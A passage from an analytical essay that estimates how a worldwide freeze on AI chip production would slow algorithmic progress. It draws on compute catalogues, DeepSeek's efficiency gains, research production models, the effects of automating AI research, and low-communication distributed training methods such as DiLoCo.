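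Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these do the same calculation more efficiently, for instance by dividing it differently among chips. The result is mathematically identical, so researchers can check it with a few training steps instead of training a whole model. They may still need many chips at once. Developing one method for splitting a model across a cluster required the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

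For the other 27, experiment compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the researchers' hardware grew by a factor of 2.1. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth.

### How many innovations a cap would have blocked

Barnett then worked out which innovations researchers could still have developed under a strict limit on computation. Capping each project at the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would limiting each research group to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A hardware-only pause would be far milder than either cap, since it would leave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with more than a million H100-equivalents each.

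But the innovations that fit under the GPT-2 cap are mostly old, and all eight from 2024 exceeded it. The result for eight H100s is also less certain, because Barnett could find hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of the 13 without figures, 12 exceeded the GPT-2 cap, so many of them probably ran on larger clusters. The true share excluded by a limit of eight H100s may therefore be well above half.

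Researchers could partly get around a hardware limit by running their chips for longer. Eight H100s, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, could do about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. That is more than Barnett's estimate for about nine in ten of the innovations, though methods for coordinating large clusters would still need a large cluster.

Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable. In the ablation study by Gundlach and colleagues, two innovations, the Transformer and the 2022 correction, supplied most of the total efficiency gain. The Transformer would have fit easily within both of Barnett's limits, while the correction took about 50 times as much compute as the GPT-2 cap allows. Josephson argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that hardware controls would therefore slow progress without stopping it. The correction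 fits that argument well, but the Transformer fits it badly because its inventors could see its value in small tests, even though that value grew with scale.

Barnett's totals understate the compute that research requires. They leave out failed experiments and most of the later work needed to show that a method still helps in a large model. That later work can take more compute than the original research. The research that introduced fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek's later validation used 8.6 × 10²². The catalogue also excludes post-training and whatever closed laboratories have kept secret. But the totals come from research done when compute was fairly plentiful. With less of it, researchers would have run smaller tests and abandoned bad ideas sooner.

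If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and, excluding innovations that need negligible FLOP, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at those levels could slow progress. If OpenAI gave half of its end-2025 chips to experiments under a freeze, it could run about 870 tests of that size at once in 2028. If the hardware needed per test kept growing 2.1-fold a year, that number would fall to about 90 by 2031.

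That decline depends on researchers needing ever-larger tests, but they may simply use whatever hardware they have. In Barnett's data, groups with more hardware also used more FLOP in their experiments. Someone with 1,000 chips will probably run a bigger test than someone with eight, even when the smaller test would have answered the question.

### DeepSeek's cheap training run

Barnett infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably already have enough hardware for the experiments. The usual example is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. Its full training took 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. Meta spent 30.8 million H100 hours on Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse, according to Sanderson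 and colleagues.

Most of that 11-fold difference comes from the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, which is also 11 times as many, and both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

Other methods helped DeepSeek get more out of restricted chips. As *How DeepSeek Did It* explains, the company used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic and higher precision for the rest. Chips in the same server could exchange data four times faster than chips in different servers, so DeepSeek sent each token to experts on at most four servers. Its engineers also divided each chip's work in two, so that the chip could compute on one part while exchanging data for the other. To save memory during inference, they compressed the key-value cache to 70 kilobytes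 per token, as little as a seventh of what competing models needed, according to TechNode (2025).

At $2 per chip-hour, the training cost about $5.6 million. Many people concluded from this figure that advanced AI no longer needed many chips. Policy analyst Gregory Allen rejected that conclusion in testimony to the U.S. House science committee, pointing out that the figure leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments and the computation for serving users.

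Barnett's catalogue gives a minimum for the compute those experiments used. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3, and the published experiments on those five add up to 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a sixth of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the rule of thumb gives for pre-training the model. At the speed of the final run, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s could have done all five sets of experiments in nine days. This excludes failed attempts, which probably took much longer.

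### Chip-constrained laboratories in 2026

DeepSeek's next major generation is both more efficient and, in its largest version, much more expensive to train. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes two models, and the rule of thumb gives their approximate pre-training compute:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
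| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Flash is the best evidence here that capability can rise without more training compute. Before post-training, it beat V3.2, an updated version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's internal tests, although its pre-training took about a quarter less compute than V3's. V4-Flash would have needed even less compute just to match V3.2, so the comparison gives only a minimum for the efficiency gain. V4-Pro, the more capable model, took about three times as much compute as V3.

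Both V4 models use Muon, the training method from the NanoGPT speedrun. They also need much less computation and memory to process very long texts. Some layers merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and then use only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge many more tokens at a time and use all the merged entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs. The savings should be smaller for an ordinary conversation. This efficiency may also come with weaknesses. Ferreira (2026), in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, reports that the newer V4.1 Flash is more prone to hallucination, or making things up, than closed competitors.

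Despite these gains, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently regards chips as the company's main problem. A transcript of his May meeting with investors leaked in July, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is authentic (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). In minutes seen by Yicai Global, Liang attributes all the differences from American companies in talent, models and applications to computing power.

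He put DeepSeek's capacity at about 20,000 H100-equivalents, according to Digital Citizen, a little over 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. According to TechNews, he also said this could support models on the order of ten billion parameters. He presumably meant the parameters used for each token, since V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion in total.

Liang was asking investors for money, so he had a reason to blame a problem that money could help solve. At the speed of V3's final run, 20,000 H100-equivalents could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about 17 days. If his figure is right, the shortage probably hurts DeepSeek most in experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users, or when it wants to train a much larger model.

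Estimates of how far Chinese laboratories trail the frontier vary:

- *DeepSeek-V4* puts its best model three to six months behind on standard reasoning tests.
- Liang says China's AI industry trails by six to 18 months, mainly for lack of computing power, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months.

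DeepSeek's estimate covers only reasoning tests, and its model does worse against closed competitors on tests of knowledge. Even a lag of 18 months would be short for a company with so few chips, but the lag shows only how quickly a laboratory can follow others that have far more chips.

### What a worldwide freeze would change

Chinese laboratories never had to work with a fixed chip stock. DeepSeek acquired much of its 20,000 H100-equivalents recently. Liang argues that Huawei's systems can replace Nvidia's, although it takes four Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip. Wu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek begins in-house AI chip development to cut reliance on NVIDIA* that DeepSeek has started designing its own chip. A worldwide fabrication pause would eliminate both Huawei and in-house designs as sources of new chips. Even V4-Flash, which needed less training compute than V3, came from research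 done on a growing supply of chips.

These laboratories could also use chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that another company ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. A US rule has required licences for large-scale access of this kind since 19 November. A worldwide freeze on chip production would not itself ban renting, but any chip one laboratory rented would be unavailable to others.

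The new rule may soon give better evidence about scarcity than DeepSeek-V3 does. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. If that happened, better methods alone would not have kept Moonshot on schedule. But losing computing it already uses is harsher than a freeze, and the time between releases doesn't measure how much each new model improves.

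Chinese developers could also learn from stronger American models. In one project described in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. The American model does the compute-heavy reasoning once, and the Chinese developer can reuse the result. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

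A recent delay at Z.ai suggests that distillation matters a good deal. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but had not by the 26th. One of The Business Times' sources attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation at American companies, and says the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets the model match those with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, better methods made up for some of the missing scale, but Z.ai has an interest in making the claim.

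During a freeze, the owners of closed models could still try to block distillation, but they could not stop followers from downloading open models. If the leaders' progress slowed, followers would have fewer new advances to learn from once they caught up.

Followers also draw on published research. Twelve of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from outside DeepSeek, many from American companies and universities. Chinese laboratories could keep using such work during a worldwide freeze, but the researchers producing it would no longer have a growing supply of chips either.

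## Models of what happens to research when compute stops growing

If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a frozen chip stock would provide 243 times its original effective compute after five years. But researchers need chips to test ideas for improving efficiency, so a freeze would slow their work too. Economists model this dependence with a research production function, a formula that relates the rate of progress to inputs such as experiments and researchers' time.

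### Experiments as the only input

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a version with a single input:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × E^λ

The proportional growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, (dA/dt) ÷ A, is k × E^λ ÷ A^b, where A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, E is the experiment compute used each year and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiment compute helps. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as much experiment compute to double its rate of progress. The exponent b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless experiment compute rises.

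For efficiency to keep growing at a steady rate, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^b. In the long run, this gives:

growth of efficiency = (λ ÷ b) × growth of experiment compute

Both growth rates here are in doublings per year.

The model measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with 50% success. The time horizon and OpenAI's compute for research and training have both grown exponentially. In this model, that can happen only if the horizon is a power of effective training compute. Growth in compute then raises the horizon by allowing both larger training runs and more experiments. If compute grows half as fast, both contributions halve, so the time horizon also grows half as fast.

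Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of language models that come in several sizes. Within each family, training compute varies but the training methods stay the same. If the model is right, plotting the horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and training text. The slope was about 0.45, which means that ten times more training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The lines flatten slightly at the highest levels of compute.

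This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't show how experiments lead to better methods, because the methods within each family never change. The research half of the model is an assumption. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out from the start the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress without more chips.

Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the model forecasts that an AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For a success rate of 80%, the delay is seven years. A compute freeze would be much more severe than this slowdown.

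### When experiment compute stays constant

The proportional rule implies that if compute stopped growing, capability growth would fall to zero in the long run. In the meantime, researchers would keep running experiments and efficiency would keep rising, but more and more slowly.

If E is constant, the growth rate *g* falls as A rises. Efficiency grows at rate *g*, so *g* itself shrinks at a proportional rate of b × *g*:

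dg/dt = −b × g²

The solution, with *g₀* as the growth rate when the freeze begins and efficiency starting at 1, is:

g(t) = g₀ ÷ (1 + b × g₀ × t)

A(t) = (1 + b × g₀ × t)^(1/b)

The table starts from efficiency that triples each year, so *g₀* is ln 3, or about 1.1. The values of b are illustrations.

| Years after the freeze | Efficiency if b = 1 | Efficiency if b = 0.5 | Efficiency at the old rate |
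|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1× | 2.4× | 3× |
| 2 | 3.2× | 4.4× | 9× |
| 5 | 6.5× | 14× | 243× |
| 10 | 12× | 42× | 59,000× |

The freeze has little effect in the first year but a very large one by the fifth, when efficiency is still rising by 18% a year if b is 1 and by 34% if b is 0.5.

The slowdown greatly delays small clusters. In the earlier example, 1,000 H100s needed a 23-fold efficiency gain to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in 100 days. If efficiency kept tripling every year, that gap would close in 2.9 years. In this model, closing it without distillation takes about 7 years if b is 0.5 and 20 years if b is 1.

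A starting rate of three times a year may be too high, because some past efficiency gains came from using the same methods in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from Gundlach and colleagues' ablation study to calculate that holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP lengthens the doubling time of efficiency from about 7 months to about 13, which is equivalent to 1.9 times a year. At that starting rate, efficiency would rise 4.2-fold over five years of frozen compute if b is 1, and 6.8-fold if b is 0.5.

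The same evidence could also justify a higher forecast. If each level of compute makes new methods worthwhile, as Forethought suggests, a freeze at today's scale would leave researchers with methods that were not useful at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The past rate of progress at a small scale would then be a poor guide to how many methods remain at a large one.

### Adding researchers

A freeze on chips wouldn't stop laboratories from hiring. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace E in the formula with a mixture of experiment compute and researchers, L:

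research effort = E^(1−a) × L^a

The weight *a* is how much researchers matter relative to experiments. Using estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for *a* and 0.95 for λ ÷ b, and staff growth of 1.6 times a year, they find that halving compute growth would cut time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Because the long-run formula is linear, stopping compute growth entirely would cut it by about 90%.

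With those figures, efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 35% a year, as long as staff numbers kept rising by 60% a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite faster hiring at leading laboratories, with staff numbers growing two- to threefold a year, which would support efficiency growth of 1.6- to 2-fold a year. However, no company can triple its staff every year for long, and the new researchers would share the same chips.

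Whitfill and colleagues point out that hiring and chip purchases may slow together because the same investment pays for both. That makes sense if investors lose interest in AI. Under a legal freeze, though, companies would still have the money they had set aside for chips and could spend some of it on researchers and data.

### Why the starting date matters

The AI Futures Model uses assumptions like these to estimate when AI will reach certain milestones. The scenario in *AI 2027* used an earlier version of the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two of the milestones: an Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

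A 2026 calculation with the model used the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, and stopped the growth of both training and experiment compute:

| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Time from the stop to Automated Coder | From Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | No stop | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | 12 years instead of 3 | Well over 5 years |
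| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 2.2 years instead of 1.2 | About 4 years |

Waiting two years to start the freeze cuts the delay from nine years to about one. By 2029, companies have installed two more years' worth of chips and done most of the research that the milestone requires. A freeze also slows research only gradually. Starting in 2029 still makes the later stage, from Automated Coder to superintelligence, about three times as long.

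In early 2026, AI Futures reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If that date is right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would begin a year and a half before the milestone, and the nine-year estimate of the delay is probably too high.

The fourfold slowdown in the 2027 case depends on assumptions about how much compute contributes to progress. Interviews and surveys suggest that ten times more experiment compute yields about 2.5 times as much research effort. Experiment compute has been growing about threefold a year and staff about twofold, and in the model both slow by 2030. On these numbers, experiment compute supplies roughly 70% of the growth in research effort. Without that growth in compute, the growth rate of efficiency gradually falls towards 30% of what it would have been, averaging about half over the first 12 years. Training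 compute also stops growing, which roughly doubles the slowdown again, to fourfold.

A rough calculation gives the same answer. If hardware growth directly supplies half of AI progress, and half of the remaining progress in methods also depends on hardware growth, then stopping that growth leaves progress at a quarter of its old speed. Both fractions are guesses, and more sceptical guesses are that a worldwide halt in chip production would slow progress by a factor of only 1.3 to 3, on the grounds that the world may already have enough chips for very dangerous AI. The delay could also be longer if current models lack some ability that only appears in much larger ones, because researchers might struggle to find it with the chips they have.

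Researchers would also adapt, which these formulas capture only crudely. Running an experiment that wastes compute to get an answer sooner makes sense only while chips are plentiful.

The same approach can estimate the effect of removing chips. If research effort rises with the square root of compute, a fivefold cut makes research 2.2 times slower. The survey figures behind *AI 2027* imply a twofold slowdown from the same cut. Under the AI Futures Model's assumption, a 90% cut would make research 2.5 times slower. If efficiency still tripled each year, it would make up for that cut in 2.1 years. With research 2.5 times slower, recovery would take more than five years, although developers could relearn known methods faster than discover new ones.

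### Whether AI can replace experiments

All these forecasts depend on how much research a laboratory could do with far more researchers but no more chips. That situation could soon become realistic, because AI can do a growing share of researchers' work.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the trade-off with a standard formula from economics:

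research effort = (γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × labour^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here, γ is the weight on research compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour doesn't help much when compute is fixed. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can replace most of the experiments.

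The next table fixes compute at 1, gives the two inputs equal weight and multiplies research labour:

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10× labour | Effort with 100× labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | None |

The results differ by less than a factor of five with ten times the labour, but by a factor of 35 with a hundred times as much. We would therefore learn little from small increases in staff about what a huge workforce of AI researchers could do.

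To estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If firms responded by buying far more computing per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

But the frontier models also grew. An experiment that tells a laboratory something useful about its next model may need to be nearly as big as that model. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments:

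near-frontier experiments ∝ research compute ÷ training compute

The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In this version, the estimated σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies almost perfect complements.

The data can't settle which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no data series for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI's Josh You, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimated that OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024, which is a very different ratio. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but any change over time could badly distort the estimate for near-frontier experiments. Calculating compute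 prices differently also lowered the estimate of 2.58 to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1.

In the second version, research compute has to grow during a boom just to keep up with the size of training runs. Under a freeze, training runs would stop growing too, so a laboratory could keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments each year without more chips. But additional AI researchers would add almost nothing, and efficiency would follow the slowing path calculated above for constant experiment compute.

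The best argument for substitution is that small experiments can predict large results. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed less computation than GPT-2. Developers already extrapolate from small models to large ones, and AI may make those extrapolations more accurate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. A laboratory that can rule out more bad ideas before testing them needs fewer chips to find each good idea.

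At the other extreme, a commenter in a forum discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes algorithmic progress as "just 'compute' in a trenchcoat". On this view, good ideas have always been abundant, and researchers need chips to find out which ones work. For example, the commenter says researchers had shortcut connections, a feature of some successful later networks, decades before they could use them. Another participant thinks algorithmic progress is unlikely to slow much. The history is consistent with both views, as the Transformer and the 2022 correction showed.

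### Automated researchers on a fixed chip stock

AI already does much of the work inside leading laboratories. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

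These figures measure how much labour AI can replace. A company could automate all its coding and still wait for the same experiments to finish, so the figures don't show how far AI can replace chips.

If AI eventually replaces human researchers completely, each gain in inference efficiency will let the same chips run more AI researchers, so research labour will grow along with A. If labour were the only input, the growth rate of efficiency would be proportional to A^(λ−b). Progress on fixed chips would then speed up if λ ÷ b, called the return to research effort, were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

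Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return in three areas of AI research. If the return stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. This would be the worst case for a hardware-only pause, because progress would be faster than before the freeze.

Experiments are the most obvious bottleneck. With the figures for OpenAI used above, labour's weight of 0.67 reduces a return of 0.95 to about 0.64, and progress slows even with fully automated research. If b is 1 and efficiency initially triples each year, it rises about 20-fold over five years. That is three times the gain with constant research effort, but far below the 243-fold gain if efficiency kept tripling every year. This excludes any initial jump in speed when the AI researchers start work.

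*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models a situation close to a freeze, in which the chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. In the model, AI progress accelerates only if AI takes over more research tasks quickly enough and also needs less computation for the tasks it already does. Both are necessary because taking over more tasks spreads the same chips across more work, and even if AI becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of progress.

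Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the paper's simulations, which use ranges from published evidence. The paper warns against treating that share as a probability. Acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The 49% figure is probably too high for a freeze. The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out the need for experiments. It also calculates the return to research by dividing past efficiency growth by the growth in staff alone, which gives 1.07, even though laboratories were also buying chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues recommend weighting each input by its share of spending. If staff account for a third of spending and compute for the rest, and compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the return falls to about 0.85. The spending shares are rough,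 but the lower return changes the result from slight acceleration to gradual slowdown.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the feedback is now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the current gain per point, based on reported gains from coding agents, is about 9%. That number has been rising, so a freeze that started with today's AI researchers could look quite different a few years later.

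Acceleration could also be temporary. AI agents can most easily improve things they can check quickly, such as the speed of a piece of code. If two steps each use half the compute in training, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, total compute falls by only about half because the other step hasn't changed. Some improvements, such as better utilisation, also have a natural limit.

AI systems that do research also need chips. Under a freeze, a laboratory could run more of them only by making inference more efficient or by taking chips from other uses. Suppose, for illustration, that research effort rises with the square root of experiment compute and with the fourth root of the number of AI researchers, because they interfere with one another when they work in parallel. The best split would then give two thirds of the research chips to experiments and one third to AI researchers.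 Moving that third away from experiments would by itself slow research by about 18%, so the AI researchers would have to make up for that loss before they produced any net gain.

This competition would make fully automated research more sensitive to the loss of chips. A fivefold cut in chips would reduce both the experiments and the number of AI researchers. Under these assumptions, research would slow about 3.3-fold, compared with 2.2-fold for a laboratory that kept all its human researchers.

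## Training one model across existing clusters

Under a freeze, a lab could still enlarge its biggest training run by giving it more of the chips it already owns. The earlier estimate was that OpenAI could make its biggest run ten to twenty times larger. This only works if chips in different data centres can train one model together, which is much harder than using them separately.

### Why chips normally sit close together

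One reason is memory. During training, chips store corrections and running averages alongside the model's parameters. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter for a common setup. A model with 535 billion parameters needs about 8,600 gigabytes, while one Nvidia B200 chip has about 200. At least 44 chips have to share one copy of the model, and they exchange intermediate results within every training step, so they need extremely fast links.

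Developers then run many such copies at once, a method called data parallelism. Each copy processes a different part of a batch of text and computes how its parameters should change to reduce its errors. The copies average these changes, apply the result and start the next step with identical parameters. The chips may do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. At each step, all of them wait for the slowest chip.

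Suppose two sites train a model with 100 billion parameters and store each proposed change in two bytes. One exchange is then 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, which takes 160 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits per second. If a training step takes 5 seconds of computing, the result depends almost entirely on how often the sites exchange changes:

| Exchange | Computing between exchanges | Time to send | Share of time spent computing |
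|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 5 s | 160 s | 3% |
| After every 500 steps | 2,500 s | 160 s | 94% |
| After every 500 steps, with changes cut to four bits | 2,500 s | 40 s | 98% |

Home connections are far slower. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years if the computers exchanged data after every step, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

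### Exchanging changes less often

The best-known way around this is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Every site starts a round with the same model and its own share of the training text. It trains alone for *H* steps, then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the shared model:

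average change = (sum over all sites of: starting parameters − site's parameters after *H* steps) ÷ number of sites

new shared parameters = outer update(starting parameters, average change)

The simplest outer update would subtract the average change, which is the same as averaging the sites' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, so the shared model also keeps moving in the direction of earlier rounds, which improves the result a lot. With eight sites, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, though only on small models.

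The copies drift apart between exchanges, and the drift costs some accuracy. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured that cost with an exchange every 30 steps. The table gives the change in prediction error compared with ordinary training on the same amount of text:

| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
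|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

More copies make the model worse, but the penalty shrinks as models grow. A penalty of 1.1% is about what ordinary training would suffer if it lost a fifth of its computation, judging by how the error falls between the study's models with 1.3 billion and 2.4 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates a larger loss from the same results. It finds that going from one copy to eight wastes a third of the computation, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much. It compares against a single copy trained with DiLoCo's outer update, which does slightly better than ordinary training.

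Extending that trend to 10,000 copies gives a sixfold loss, but this estimate is unreliable because the data stop at eight copies and the extrapolation doesn't account for the improvement with model size.

Successors to DiLoCo reduce the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the link carries a steady flow instead of a burst. SparseLoCo sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes and adds the rest to the next round. Each change it sends takes two bits, plus 12 bits for its position. Each group of 4,096 changes therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, a 146-fold reduction.

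Slow or failed sites are a separate problem. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which proposes replacing exact synchronisation with approximate mixing, describes DiLoCo's exchanges as still heavy on bandwidth and brittle when sites lag or fail. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo addresses slow and failed sites. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested it on models with up to 9 billion parameters in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program merges the updates that have arrived after a short grace period, giving more weight to groups of chips that processed more text. A group that fails drops out, and copies the current state from another group when it returns.

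Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training that could drop the failed chips and continue on the rest did useful work 58% of the time. Splitting the chips into eight decoupled groups raised that to 88%, and the resulting models scored about the same. The failures were simulated, and the real experiments used only on the order of a thousand chips.

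### Joining a company's data centres

A company with large data centres may not need any of these methods, because it can buy faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster spread over 23 American sites and connected by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. The cluster's 3.7 million chips would train a model with 72 trillion parameters and exchange updates after every step, as in ordinary training.

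Each training step would take almost 5 seconds, so Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for each exchange. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the fibre. Sending the changes takes most of the remaining time and would require links of 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The exchanges would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

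Training one model across existing clusters has partial precedents. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Power is the main motive. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that power and cooling limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join them across regions. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one big campus where they can get enough power, because long links add points of failure, take more engineering and need permits from many authorities.

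Low-communication methods let a company use the network links it already has. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

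This demonstration used a 12-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by the standards of the leading laboratories, so it can't show whether the method works for their largest runs. Charles and colleagues found that the accuracy penalty was smallest for the biggest models, which is encouraging for Google. The question matters little to a company that can afford to connect its clusters with fibre.

### Training over the public internet

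Volunteers and small companies have much less hardware. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. The machines trained separately for 38 minutes at a time and then spent about 8 minutes sharing their changes to the model, so they were computing 82% of the time.

In *Covenant-72B* (March 2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues describe what they call the largest run of this kind. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join without permission, and a cryptocurrency network paid contributors. An automatic check scored each contribution by whether it improved the model. Each round had up to 20 contributors, 16.9 on average, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

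| Run | Where | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
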